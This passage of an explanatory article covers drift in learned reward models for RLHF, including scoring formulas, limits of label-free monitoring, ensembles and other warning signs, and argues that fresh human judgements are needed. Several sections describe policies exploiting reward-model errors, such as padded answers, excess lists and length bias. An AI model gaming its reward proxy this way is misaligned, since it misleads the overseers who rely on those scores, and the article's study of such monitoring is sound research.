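# Proxy drift in learned models of human values

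## How a model of human judgement is built, and what it means for it to drift

A reward model is a neural network that takes a piece of AI output and returns a number meant to predict how much people would approve of it. AI developers train reward models because human judgement is slow and expensive. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals compared AI work with human work in their own occupations, and each comparison took over an hour on average. Training a language model can require many thousands of judgements, so developers collect a limited number from people and use a reward model for the rest.

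The source is the people whose judgements the network learned to predict. A proxy is any learned model that stands in for them, and the policy is the AI system whose outputs the proxy scores. Proxy drift is the growth after training in the gap between the proxy's scores and the judgements the source would give.

### From comparisons to a score

The procedure took roughly its present form in two papers from OpenAI. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) showed paid raters a Reddit post with two candidate summaries and asked which was better. They trained a reward model to predict the choices, then trained a language model to write summaries that scored well. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended this to general requests and called the result InstructGPT. About 40 contractors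 first wrote example answers for the language model to imitate, then ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same prompt. Ranking produces comparisons quickly, since a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs.

Developers ask for comparisons partly because judging is easier than writing. As Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of a course on these methods, people can often tell which of two answers is better well before they could produce the better one.

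A formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 turns the choices into scores. If output A has score a and output B has score b, then

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that a person picks A. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference matters, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, so scores of 12 and 11 also give 73%. A score of 2 therefore has no meaning on its own. Ouyang and colleagues chose a zero point by shifting the scores so that their contractors' example answers averaged zero.

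To fit the network, developers usually take a language model and attach a small output layer that produces one number. For each comparison, they adjust the weights to raise the probability the network gave to the person's choice. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. In the example it is 0.31 if the person picked A and 1.31 if the person picked B, so the less probable choice moves the weights further. If people pick A in 73 of 100 such cases, the adjustments in the two directions cancel and the score difference settles at 1. The difference therefore measures how reliably people choose A, which is not quite the same as how much better A is.

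A proxy is calibrated if its probabilities match the frequencies with which people choose. Across all the pairs where it gives one output a 73% chance of being chosen, people should choose that output about 73% of the time. Calibration can fail while accuracy stays the same. For example, doubling every score would not change which output in each pair scores higher, but it would turn a probability of 73% into 88%.

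Other kinds of model serve the same purpose. A developer can prompt a language model to act as an AI judge and grade outputs. Written rubrics give the grader explicit criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) has a language model draft weighted criteria for each question, sorted into essential, important and optional ones, plus common pitfalls. Some proxies predict individual people's choices. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes one that takes account of what an assistant remembers about its user. When people strongly preferred one of two answers to their own queries, it predicted their choice 72.8% of the time, against 59.6% for a language model asked directly. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes human-trained reward models, AI judges and programmatic checks such as software tests all as imperfect substitutes for an objective that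 nobody can score directly.

### Putting the score to use

The simplest use is best-of-n selection, which draws n outputs from the policy, scores them all, and keeps the highest-scoring one, without changing the policy's weights. Reinforcement learning has the policy produce outputs and changes its weights to make the high-scoring ones more likely.

Either way, the system ends up producing a different mix of outputs from the one it started with, and developers usually measure the change by KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. For each output the new policy produces, they divide its probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one, and take the natural logarithm of that ratio. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over everything the new policy produces. It is zero if nothing has changed. If every output the new policy produces is eight times as likely as before,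 it is ln 8, or about 2.1.

In reinforcement learning, developers commonly subtract a penalty proportional to this log ratio from the proxy's score. Stiennon and colleagues included the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single style of output and to keep its outputs close to the kind the reward model was trained on.

For best-of-n, the standard expression for the KL divergence is

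ln n − (n − 1)/n

The formula comes from describing each output by its rank, a number u spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of n draws has density n·u^(n−1), and the average of ln u under that density is −1/n, so the average log ratio is ln n − (n − 1)/n. This gives 1.2 for n = 8, 3.2 for n = 64 and 5.2 for n = 512. It grows slowly because each doubling of n adds at most about 0.7.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the expression, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a policy with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Selection can at most make the better output certain, which doubles its probability, so the true divergence never exceeds ln 2 (about 0.69), while the expression grows without limit as n increases. The expression is close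 to the true divergence when the policy is unlikely to produce the same output twice among the n draws, which is a reasonable assumption for long texts but not for yes-or-no answers.

Reinforcement learning can move a model much further from its starting point than best-of-n selection. The larger of the final summarisers that Stiennon and colleagues trained had a KL divergence of 14 from its starting point. By the formula, best-of-n would need about 3.3 million samples per post to get that far.

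### Error and drift

Proxy error is the difference between the proxy's verdict on an item and the verdict the source would give on reflection. Some of this error is present when training ends. For example, the summarisation reward model was biased towards longer summaries. When raters' edits to improve a summary also shortened it, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. This bias comes from the original fit and could stay the same size for years.

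Drift is growth in the error after that point, and it has three causes.

**The inputs change.** Stiennon and colleagues also tested ROUGE, an older automatic measure that counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one. ROUGE matched the raters' choices about 57% of the time on summaries from a model trained only by imitation, but about 50% of the time, or chance level, on summaries from the model they had trained with human feedback. ROUGE is a fixed formula, not a learned proxy, but it makes a clear example because the summaries changed between the tests and the formula did not. Optimisation often changes the inputs, which partly explains Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

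The same team worried about "labeler drift", in which raters gradually shift their criteria as they gain experience or as new raters join. To check for this, they kept including comparisons between the same two kinds of summary in new batches of work. The raters' preference stayed roughly constant, so the team identified a possible mechanism for drift and a way to monitor it, but did not observe a case. Lambert makes the stronger claim that preferences drift both during and after labelling.

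A developer may alter the proxy by retraining it, swapping the model underneath an AI judge, or changing how it reports its answers. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, kept a judge's prompt and settings fixed and changed only the output format, from a structured data object to a single bare symbol. The two versions gave the same verdict on 47.2% of 500 items. Between them, 146 verdicts moved from the first answer to the second, and only 3 moved the other way. Rescoring an anchor set, a fixed collection of items with stored human judgements, can detect this kind of change.

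A frozen model, one whose weights and settings nobody changes, can still drift, because its error also depends on the items it scores and the people it stands in for, and both can change. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) sets out the standard distinction for monitoring any predictive system, between "virtual" drift, in which the distribution of inputs changes, and "real" drift, in which the right answer for a given input changes, as it does when people revise their views.

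Virtual drift would be harmless for a proxy with no errors, but it can raise the error rate of a proxy that makes some. Suppose a proxy errs on 5% of everyday questions and 40% of technical ones. If technical questions make up a tenth of the traffic, its overall error rate is 8.5%. If they grow to half, the rate rises to 22.5%, even though the proxy's verdict on any given question hasn't changed. A shift towards everyday questions would lower the error rate. Hinder and colleagues would still call that drift, since they define drift as any change in the distribution of the data. Proxy drift covers only changes that increase the error.

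### How far people agree with one another

All of this assumes that human judgement gives a single verdict for the proxy to match, but people often disagree. The contractors who supplied InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who supplied none agreed with one another 77.3% of the time. Later figures are similar, even for long pieces of professional work. Patwardhan and colleagues found 70.8% agreement between human experts and 65.7% between the experts and an AI grader. They counted it as half an agreement when one grader called a tie and the other had a preference.

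A proxy could probably predict a rater's choices more often than the 72.6% of the time that two raters agree. Suppose each comparison has a verdict that raters would reach on reflection, and each rater independently gives that verdict with the same probability. Two raters agree when both give it or both miss it, so 72.6% agreement implies that each gives it about 84% of the time. A proxy that always gave that verdict would therefore match a single rater's choices about 84% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues reported that their reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by raters whose data they were trained on, and 69.6% of those made by other raters. On these assumptions, the first figure implies that the reward models were about as reliable as one more rater.

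The assumptions are crude, since some disagreements reflect different values rather than slips. Even where they hold, combining several people's judgements tends to cancel their individual slips, whereas rerunning an equally accurate reward model on the same item repeats its mistake. In the summarisation project, taking the majority view of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

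People also answer inconsistently when they repeat the same comparison. Ten participants in the memory study repeated their comparisons after three days, with their earlier answers hidden, and chose the same side in 51 of 75 cases (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% when the first preference had been strong and 58.6% when it had been slight. The sample is small, but three days is a short time for values to change, so most of the inconsistency is presumably noise. Evidence that the source has drifted has to show a change larger than this noise.

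A proxy also depends on whose judgements it learns from. Ouyang and colleagues said that their method fits a model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their raters and researchers, and not to "human values" in general. Jha measured how much the choice of group can matter, using a public dataset in which two experts and two crowd workers had judged each comparison. The two experts gave different labels 50.1% of the time. This looks worse than InstructGPT's figure, probably in part because the scale allowed ties. On items where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers did too, the groups still chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. A developer who trained a proxy on the crowd workers and later checked it against the experts could mistake that difference for drift, even though neither the proxy nor anyone's opinion had changed.

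## Why no test inside the system can reveal its drift

A developer who has deployed a reward model has the human comparisons from training, the model's weights, and every output the model has scored since, along with the scores. A short proof shows that, in general, these data cannot be used to determine how often people still agree with the model. If they could, the developer could avoid most of the expense of collecting fresh human judgements.

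### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose a reward model picks the better of two answers, and its picks matched people's choices 90% of the time when training ended. The policy then starts opening its answers by praising the user's question, which no answer in the training data did. The developer gathers 1,000 new pairs of answers and runs the reward model on them.

In one possible world, people don't mind the praise and would agree with the reward model on 900 of the 1,000 new pairs. In another, they find it grating and would agree on only 400. The two worlds differ only in how people would judge the new pairs, and nobody has asked them, so the training data, the new pairs, the scores and the weights are identical in both.

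A label-free check is any test that uses only the inputs and the model's own outputs or internals. Such a check starts from the same data in both worlds, so it returns the same answer in both. (If it uses random numbers, each answer has the same probability in both.) An answer of 90% is correct in the 90% world and 50 points too high in the 40% world. An answer of 65% is off by 25 points in each. No answer can do better than that, because for any estimate v,

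|v − 90| + |v − 40| ≥ 50

and so at least one of the two errors is 25 points or more. More computation does not help, since a longer calculation on the same data also gives the same result in both worlds.

Replacing the estimate with a simple alarm doesn't help. An alarm that goes off four times out of five when people agree with the model only 40% of the time also goes off four times out of five when they still agree with it 90% of the time.

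The argument also holds without the new habit, if people instead change their minds about a familiar kind of answer, for example by tiring of long ones. The stored comparisons record what people thought at the time, so they can't show whether opinion has changed since.

The developer can tell the two worlds apart by collecting fresh judgements. Suppose the developer picks one of the new pairs at random and asks someone from the source to judge it. That judgement has a 90% chance of agreeing with the reward model in one world and a 40% chance in the other, so agreement favours the 90% world by 2.25 to 1, and disagreement favours the 40% world by 6 to 1. If the developer starts out thinking the two worlds equally likely and 9 of 10 judgements agree with the model, the odds become 2.25⁹ / 6, or about 246 to 1, in favour of the 90% world. If only 4 of 10 agree, the odds become about 1,820 to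 1 in favour of the 40% world. Ten judgements are enough here only because the two agreement rates are so far apart. The same 9 out of 10 would favour 90% agreement over 80% by just 1.4 to 1, so an audit meant to catch smaller declines needs many more judgements.

### When people change and the inputs do not

Research on drift expresses the same limit with two probabilities. Let X be an item that the proxy scores and Y the verdict people give on it. P(X) describes the mix of items, and P(Y|X) gives the chance of each verdict on a particular item. Virtual drift is a change in P(X), and real drift is a change in P(Y|X). *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) states that nobody can detect a change in P(Y|X) without true labels if P(X) stays the same. An observer without labels sees only the items, and their mix has not changed.

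Often the inputs and the way people judge them change at the same time. Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025) call this mixture drift in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, and say that a label-free test can detect both it and virtual drift. But their test compares a batch of old inputs with a batch of new ones, so it detects mixture drift only through the change in P(X). If the policy starts writing longer answers, the test gives the same result whether people judge long answers as they always have or have come to dislike them.

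Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, ran four label-free monitors on records of 1.37 million loans made over 11 years. The monitors tracked the borrowers' characteristics and the credit-scoring model's scores, confidence and predictive uncertainty. They responded when Solozobov altered the borrowers' characteristics. When he altered only the relation between characteristics and outcomes, every monitor moved by exactly zero in every period. This result is not independent evidence for the rule, because the monitors do not read outcomes and so could not have responded to the change. It does show that a developer relying on these monitors would see no sign of this kind of drift.

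*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) says more cautiously that detecting real drift "typically" requires labelled data. One exception is drift that can be followed in the inputs as it happens. For example, the inputs might form two clusters, one that people approve and one that they reject, which slowly swap places. A monitor that compares only the start and the end would find clusters in the same two positions, but one that tracks them in between can work out that the labels at those positions have swapped, provided each cluster keeps its label as it moves. When people change their minds about the same answers, nothing in the answers themselves shows the change. People's complaints and corrections may show it, but those are new human judgements.

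### Estimating accuracy without judgements

A developer might hope to estimate the reward model's overall accuracy without knowing which of its verdicts are correct. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) shows when this is possible for a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. Its Proposition 1 applies to any classifier and assumes complete knowledge of the old inputs, their labels and the new inputs. Even then, a developer can determine the classifier's accuracy on the new inputs if and only if this knowledge, plus any assumptions about the shift, leaves a single possible P(Y|X), the probability of each label given an input, for those new inputs.

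Anyone who knows P(Y|X) can calculate the accuracy, which proves one direction. For the other, suppose that two versions of P(Y|X) are both consistent with the data. Wherever they differ, a classifier could pick a label that is less likely under version 1 than under version 2. Its accuracy would then be lower under version 1, and we cannot tell from the data which version is true, so we cannot determine its accuracy. Garg and colleagues conclude that finding a classifier's accuracy is in general as hard as finding the best possible classifier.

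The "only if" part applies to classifiers as a whole, not to each one separately. A reward model might err on ten items under version 1 and on ten different items under version 2. Its accuracy would then be the same under both, and the developer could know that accuracy without knowing which version was true. The developer can't know the model's accuracy when it differs between the versions that remain possible, as it does in the 90% and 40% worlds.

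It follows that no single method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with two common assumptions. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but people judge any given input as before. Under label shift, the proportions of good and bad outputs change, but what each kind looks like does not. Their example uses bell curves, but counts of answers show the same thing.

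Suppose people approved 500 of 1,000 training answers, and 450 of those were long. They rejected the other 500, of which 200 were long. A crude proxy approves every long answer and rejects every short one, so it errs on 250 answers, or 25%. Later the policy produces 1,000 new answers, 800 of them long. The table shows what each assumption implies about the new answers.

| | Training answers | New answers, if covariate shift | New answers, if label shift |
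|---|---|---|---|
| Long, people approve | 450 | 554 | 720 |
| Long, people reject | 200 | 246 | 80 |
| Short, people approve | 50 | 29 | 80 |
| Short, people reject | 300 | 171 | 120 |
| Proxy's error rate | 25% | 27.5% | 16% |

The developer cannot tell from the records whether the proxy's error rate has risen or fallen. Covariate shift and label shift would both produce the same records, with 800 long answers, 200 short ones, and a proxy that approves the long ones. Under covariate shift, the policy has only learned to write longer answers, and the error rate has risen. Under label shift, the error rate has fallen because the policy has started writing more good answers, which tend to be long.

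### Confidence, AI judges and model internals

One might expect drift to show up in a reward model's confidence, the probability it gives to its own picks. Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, applied the two-worlds argument to calibration. The calibration gap at a given confidence is the model's accuracy on items with that confidence, minus the confidence itself. The calibration error is the average size of the gap. According to Wang's self-verification theorem, any label-free estimate of the calibration error is off by at least 0.5 in the worst case, however many items the estimate uses. (The theorem includes a condition on how fast the gap can vary with confidence, and gives a smaller figure if it can vary only slowly.)

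The published proof compares a perfectly calibrated model with one that has a gap of 1 at high confidence, which is impossible. At a confidence of 0.9, the second model would have to be right 190% of the time. A gap of 1 is possible only where the confidence is 0 and the model is always right, and a gap of −1 only where the confidence is 1 and the model is always wrong.

The argument still works with feasible numbers. If a model's confidence is 0.9 on every item, its calibration error is 0 when it is right 90% of the time and 0.9 when it is never right. Any label-free estimate is off by at least 0.45 in one of the two cases. In the less extreme pair of worlds used earlier, where accuracy is either 90% or 40%, the calibration error is 0 or 0.5, so the bound is 0.25. More generally, the worst-case error is at least half the model's average confidence. Llama-3.1-405B, one of the language models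 Wang tested, had an average confidence of 0.96 on 14,042 exam questions, which gives a bound of 0.48. The correction therefore makes little difference for very confident models.

Wang also claims that self-evaluation gives "exactly zero information about calibration", which does not follow from a worst-case bound. A weather forecast can be wrong in the worst case and still be informative. In Wang's tests on the exam questions, confidence was a useful guide to accuracy in all three models, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.95. Wang's evidence for the claim is that confidence mostly showed no significant correlation with the size of the calibration gap. However, those correlations were calculated across only a few groups of items with similar confidence. Several of the results are a correlation of −0.50 with a p-value of 0.67, which is what three data points would give. So few points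 could hardly have revealed a relationship if there was one. The theorem supports the narrower claim that no label-free signal comes with a guarantee.

Asking a second AI system to judge the first doesn't remove the problem. The second system receives the same inputs and outputs in the 90% world and the 40% world, so it gives the same assessment in both. Wang states this for any evaluator, however capable. A more capable judge may well predict people's views more accurately, because it has learned more from what people have written. But that writing is also the same in both worlds, so the developer still needs people to check the judge's predictions.

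Wang argues that access to a model's weights, architecture, training data and training logs helps only if it restricts the possible calibration gaps to a simple family. A few labels can then identify the correct member of that family. Otherwise, even an auditor who can see everything inside the model faces the same kind of limit on what a given number of labels can establish. Wang explains that this is because calibration belongs to the "model-world interface", not to the model alone.

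The clearest case is a frozen reward model. If people change their minds after training, the weights stay the same, so inspecting them can't reveal the change. Inspection can still be useful. It might show, for instance, that the model scores responses higher for being longer, but whether that is a mistake depends on how much people value length.

### Why behaviour does not fix preferences

Fresh judgements separate the 90% world from the 40% world, but they record what people chose. Proxy error concerns the verdict people would give on reflection, which can differ from what they chose. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed how wide the difference could be in principle.

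Armstrong and Mindermann considered an AI system that tries to work out what a person wants from what the person does. They described the person by two unknowns. The reward function R represents what the person wants, and the planner p represents how the person turns wants into actions, including any biases and mistakes. The observed behaviour is p(R). They made the problem as easy as they could by assuming that the system can already predict perfectly what the person would do in any situation.

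Even then, for any reward function R, there is some planner that turns it into the observed behaviour. The person might want nothing and simply act this way, or might want exactly to perform these actions and do so with perfect efficiency. Reversing any explanation that fits also gives another that fits. If one explanation has a person pursuing R with planner p, another has the person wanting the opposite of R and using a planner that reverses its goal before acting on it. Both predict the same actions everywhere, so further observation cannot tell them apart.

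When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The odd explanations count as simple by this measure because each consists of little more than the behaviour itself. Reversing both the wants and the planner adds only a few instructions to the program, so simplicity can hardly distinguish what a person wants from its opposite.

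One step in their argument is the conjecture that the explanation most people would find reasonable is longer than the odd ones, because it must contain a great deal of detail about human biases. If the reasonable explanation were instead the shortest program that generates the behaviour, a preference for simplicity could pick it out, but it would still be only a few instructions shorter than the reversed version.

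More computing power does not help, because the system is already assumed to predict perfectly. It lacks assumptions about what people are likely to want or how they tend to err. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and note that people must share some of them, since people often agree about one another's motives.

Reward models rely on an assumption of this kind. Training on comparisons treats each choice as a noisy report of which answer is better. If raters tend to pick the longer of two summaries, they may value the extra detail, or they may be mistaking length for quality. The comparisons are the same in both cases, but a reward model that learned to favour length would be accurate in the first and biased in the second.

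Asking raters to reconsider provides more evidence, but their answers can depend on how they are asked. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 experiment by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky on a puzzle about rational choice. Some participants changed their minds about which answer was rational after hearing an argument for one of them. Fresh judgements can show fairly directly whether a proxy still predicts people's choices. But to infer what people would endorse on reflection, a developer also has to make assumptions about when those choices are mistaken.

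### Which assumptions would restore a check

The main objection to these results is that they describe the worst case. They show that no label-free check is right in every possible world, and many of those worlds are far-fetched. In practice, models often perform well on new inputs, and estimates made without labels are often close.

Garg and colleagues' own results provide some evidence for this objection. Their method uses labelled data from the original setting to choose a confidence threshold so that the share of items above it equals the model's accuracy. If the model is right on 85% of the old items, 85% of them lie above the threshold. The method then estimates the model's accuracy in the new setting as the share of new items above the same threshold. On a range of image and text datasets, the estimates differed from the true accuracy by 0.4 to 5.8 percentage points on average. But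 when the new images showed varieties of object that were missing from the training data, the average error was usually above 10 points, and on one dataset it was close to 20.

The objection is right that label-free estimates can be good. But Garg and colleagues could measure the errors in these estimates only because they had the true labels for the new items. A developer without those labels could not have told whether an estimate was off by 1 point or by 20. Large errors are especially a concern for reward models, because a policy in training tends to produce kinds of output that the reward model's training data lacked.

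Every successful check of this sort depends on an assumption about how the new situation relates to the old one. The main ones are:

| Assumption | What it allows | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| People judge each kind of item as before, and the training data covered every kind (covariate shift) | Apply the old error rate for each kind of item to the new mix | People change their minds, or the policy produces something new |
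| Good and bad outputs each look as they did before (label shift) | Infer the new share of good outputs from the inputs, then recalculate the error | Bad outputs come to look like good ones |
| The model's confidence still matches its accuracy | Take average confidence as the estimate of accuracy | The model is confident and wrong on new kinds of item |
| People judge old and new items by the same features | Rule out features that do not fit both sets of data | More than one set of features fits |

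The covariate shift assumption lets a developer calculate, without asking people for new judgments, how much a proxy's error rate rises when technical questions make up more of the traffic. If people have also become stricter about technical answers, the true increase is larger, but the calculation does not show it.

The assumption about shared features comes from Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Beyond Discrepancy*. They suppose that there is some way of describing the items under which new items resemble old ones and people judge both by the same rule. The difficulty is to find the right description. Suppose that the candidates are an answer's accuracy and its length. Three cases are possible:

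- The training data include long, inaccurate answers that people rejected. Length does not fit the old verdicts, so the developer can discard it without any new data.
- In the training data, accurate answers were always long, so both descriptions fit. The new answers have familiar levels of accuracy but are far longer than anything in training. By assumption, the right description makes new items resemble old ones, so unlabelled new data are enough to rule out length.
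- Accurate answers were always long in training, but the new ones are either accurate and short or inaccurate and long, all within the familiar range. Both descriptions fit everything the developer has, and they give opposite verdicts on every new answer. Only human judgements can decide between them, although Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a relatively small number will do.

The developer can test the parts of the assumptions that concern only inputs. For example, the developer can observe P(X) and so check whether the training data covered every kind of new item. Unlabelled data can also refute an assumption. In the earlier example, 90% of approved answers and 40% of rejected ones were long. Under label shift, the share of long answers must therefore lie between 40% and 90%, so a share of 95% would rule label shift out. A share of 80% would not confirm label shift, because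 covariate shift fits that figure equally well.

A test that uses no human labels cannot detect whether people still judge items as they did before, because it gives the same result either way. A test that runs a program or looks up a citation brings in new facts, so it can detect, for example, whether the program works. It still cannot detect whether people have come to feel differently about the same working program.

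Support for these assumptions therefore has to come from outside, most naturally from past experience with human judgements. Tan and colleagues describe a company that has used labelled data on many earlier occasions to establish whether drift occurred, and now wants to rely on unlabelled data alone. The earlier results show which changes in the inputs tended to accompany real trouble. Generalising from them is ordinary inductive reasoning and often sensible, and the same reasoning makes partial signals, such as disagreement between models, useful as warnings. It works to the extent that the next change resembles the earlier ones.

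## Warning signs that need no new human judgements

Checks that need no new human judgements can help a developer decide when to collect more, though they can't measure how often people still agree with the reward model. A signal is useful for this if it tends to rise when the reward model is going wrong. Developers can look at how unfamiliar the policy's outputs have become, how much several reward models disagree about them, how other AI systems judge them, and what the policy's internal activity looks like.

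### Unfamiliar outputs

A reward model is more likely to err on outputs that differ from its training data. Tracking one property at a time, such as length, misses outputs that are unusual only in combination. The Mahalanobis distance deals with this. A reward model turns each output into a list of numbers, z, before it computes a score. The developer calculates the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of these lists over a reference set of outputs, and then, for each new output,

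d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

If z is a single number, d is its distance from the mean in standard deviations. If z has several numbers, the formula also accounts for how they usually vary together. Suppose the length of an answer and its number of headings have a correlation of 0.9. An answer two standard deviations above average on both has a d² of 4.2, while one that is equally long but two standard deviations below average in headings has a d² of 80.

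In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) used this distance to flag unusual outputs, and took the share flagged as the warning sign. Their reference set came from the policy before reinforcement learning. If its lists follow a multivariate bell curve, d² follows a known distribution, so the developer can calculate the probability that an ordinary output would lie as far out as a given one. The method flags any output for which this probability is below 1%, which in the example means a d² above 9.2. About 1% of ordinary outputs would be flagged by chance, so only a share well above 1% counts as a warning.

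Across four language models and 15 datasets, outputs that exploited errors in the reward model were consistently far from the reference set. But GPT-4, not people, judged which outputs exploited errors. The result therefore shows that the distance measure matches another AI's judgements, and exploits that GPT-4 missed are not counted as failures of the measure.

Like any test of the inputs, the distance doesn't detect when people change their minds about familiar answers. It also depends on what the reward model's internal representation keeps. Miao and colleagues train this representation to discard information that does not help predict the stored preferences, which should reduce alarms about irrelevant differences. But if it discards whether a citation is real, the distance will not register invented citations. Miao and colleagues also penalise large distances during reinforcement learning,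 which favours any bad outputs that the distance fails to register. A small distance after such training is therefore weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

False alarms are common too, because a policy that has improved also produces unfamiliar outputs. Solozobov cites a study of deployed supply-chain models in which every test for changed inputs gave a highly statistically significant result, but none of the changes mattered in practice. In his own loan records, ordinary change pushed a combined severity score to its maximum in the later periods. The score could no longer distinguish ordinary change from the damage he had added, although its raw measurements still could.

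### Disagreement among reward models

An ensemble is a set of reward models that score the same outputs. The members usually share their training data but start from different random seeds, which set some of the initial weights and the order of the data. In the ensembles that *RewardUQ* (2026) describes, the members' mean serves as the score and their standard deviation as the uncertainty. A developer can also build caution into the score itself, by taking the lowest member's score or by subtracting a multiple of the variance:

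| | Five members' scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 | 2.0 | 0.14 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
| Answer B | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.0 | 1.41 | 0 | 1.00 |

Since a reward model's zero point is arbitrary, scores from two members of an ensemble may not be directly comparable. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) solved this in *Helping or Herding?* by adding a training penalty that pulls the scores of the two responses in each pair towards a sum of zero.

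Early results were encouraging. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models that differed only in their seeds. A gold reward model, a larger network that stood in for the human source, supplied the training choices and measured the true quality of the results. The team flipped a quarter of the choices to imitate human disagreement. When best-of-n selection used the mean score, the gold score eventually fell as n grew, but it did not fall even at n = 12,500 when selection used the lowest score or the variance penalty. In reinforcement learning, both methods also needed a small KL penalty to prevent a fall.

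Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data for two of their three tasks and reached a less favourable conclusion. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different seeds, at each of three sizes, and made five reward models from each. All 25 reward models of a given size were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they diverged on new outputs. Two reward models from different pretraining runs chose a different best answer out of 16 more than half the time, and their disagreement grew as reinforcement learning changed the policy. Disagreement therefore rises on unfamiliar outputs, and rises more when the models have less in common.

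But some errors appeared in every member. In the human-labelled data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected assistant answers contained lists. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about 50% of the model's answers did. Summaries doubled in length, although the preferred summaries in the training data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. When the reward was factual accuracy, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Reinforcement learning against individual members produced the same habits, so the ensemble gave little warning of them.

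Some simple algebra shows why. Write member i's score for an output as

rᵢ = r* + b + eᵢ

where r* is the score that would match the source, b is the error that all members share, and eᵢ is the member's own error. Subtracting the members' mean from rᵢ leaves eᵢ − ē, where ē is the average of the individual errors. The shared error b has cancelled out, so the members' disagreement is the same whether b is 0 or 10. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, proved the corresponding result for training. As an ensemble grows, the policy's true reward approaches what it would get from training on the members' expected score, r* + b, with the remaining difference shrinking in proportion to 1/√n for n members. More members reduce the effect of the individual errors and leave b untouched.

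Ensemble members tend to share errors where data are scarce. If slightly longer summaries did slightly better in training, similar networks may all learn that longer is better and extend the rule to lengths that no rater saw. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that ensembles often estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad outputs but are overconfident far from the training data. Optimisation tends to move the policy's outputs far from that data.

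Work from 2026 supports a limited use of ensembles. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) tested several methods for identifying items on which a reward model's predictions were reliable. Ensembles generally did better than random selection on three preference datasets, but not consistently. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) explains that the variance helps only if it tracks the reward model's actual uncertainty. In *RewardUQ*'s comparison, the size and prior training of the underlying language model mattered most. Ensembles that save compute put several small output layers on one shared language model. Every member then lacks whatever that model's representation leaves out, which makes b larger relative to the individual errors.

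### The policy's hidden states

Another source of information is the policy's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer of a language model produces as it processes text. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) compared the hidden states for pairs of outputs that humans had labelled as preferred or rejected. In the deeper layers, two outputs with the same label had more similar states than two with different labels. A reward model also tended to give similar scores to outputs with similar states.

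Their method, R2M, feeds the policy's final-layer states into the reward model and gives them more weight as training proceeds. After each step, it also retrains the small part of the reward model that combines this information into a score. The reward model therefore keeps adjusting to a changing policy with little extra computation. Compared with the same reinforcement learning algorithm alone, R2M raised win rates by 5.2% to 8.0% on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model picks the winners, and by 6.3% on summaries of Reddit posts.

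R2M collects no new human judgements and takes its training labels from the reward model's own scores. For each prompt, it labels the highest-scoring output as preferred and the lowest-scoring output as rejected. If the reward model wrongly gives its top score to a padded answer, the update trains it to favour padding more strongly. Another part of the update widens the gaps between scores, which raises the reward model's confidence in its ranking without any new evidence that the ranking is right.

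The method works only if the link between hidden states and preferences still holds after the policy changes. Huang and colleagues established the link on outputs with stored human labels. A developer has no such labels for the new outputs, and reinforcement learning changes the hidden states in whatever direction raises the score. A developer could instead treat a large change in the hidden states simply as a warning. This might catch changes in the policy that are hard to see in its text, but not changes in people's views.

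### Second opinions from other AI systems

A developer can also have a second AI system judge the outputs and treat its disagreement with the reward model as a warning. This works to the extent that the two make different mistakes.

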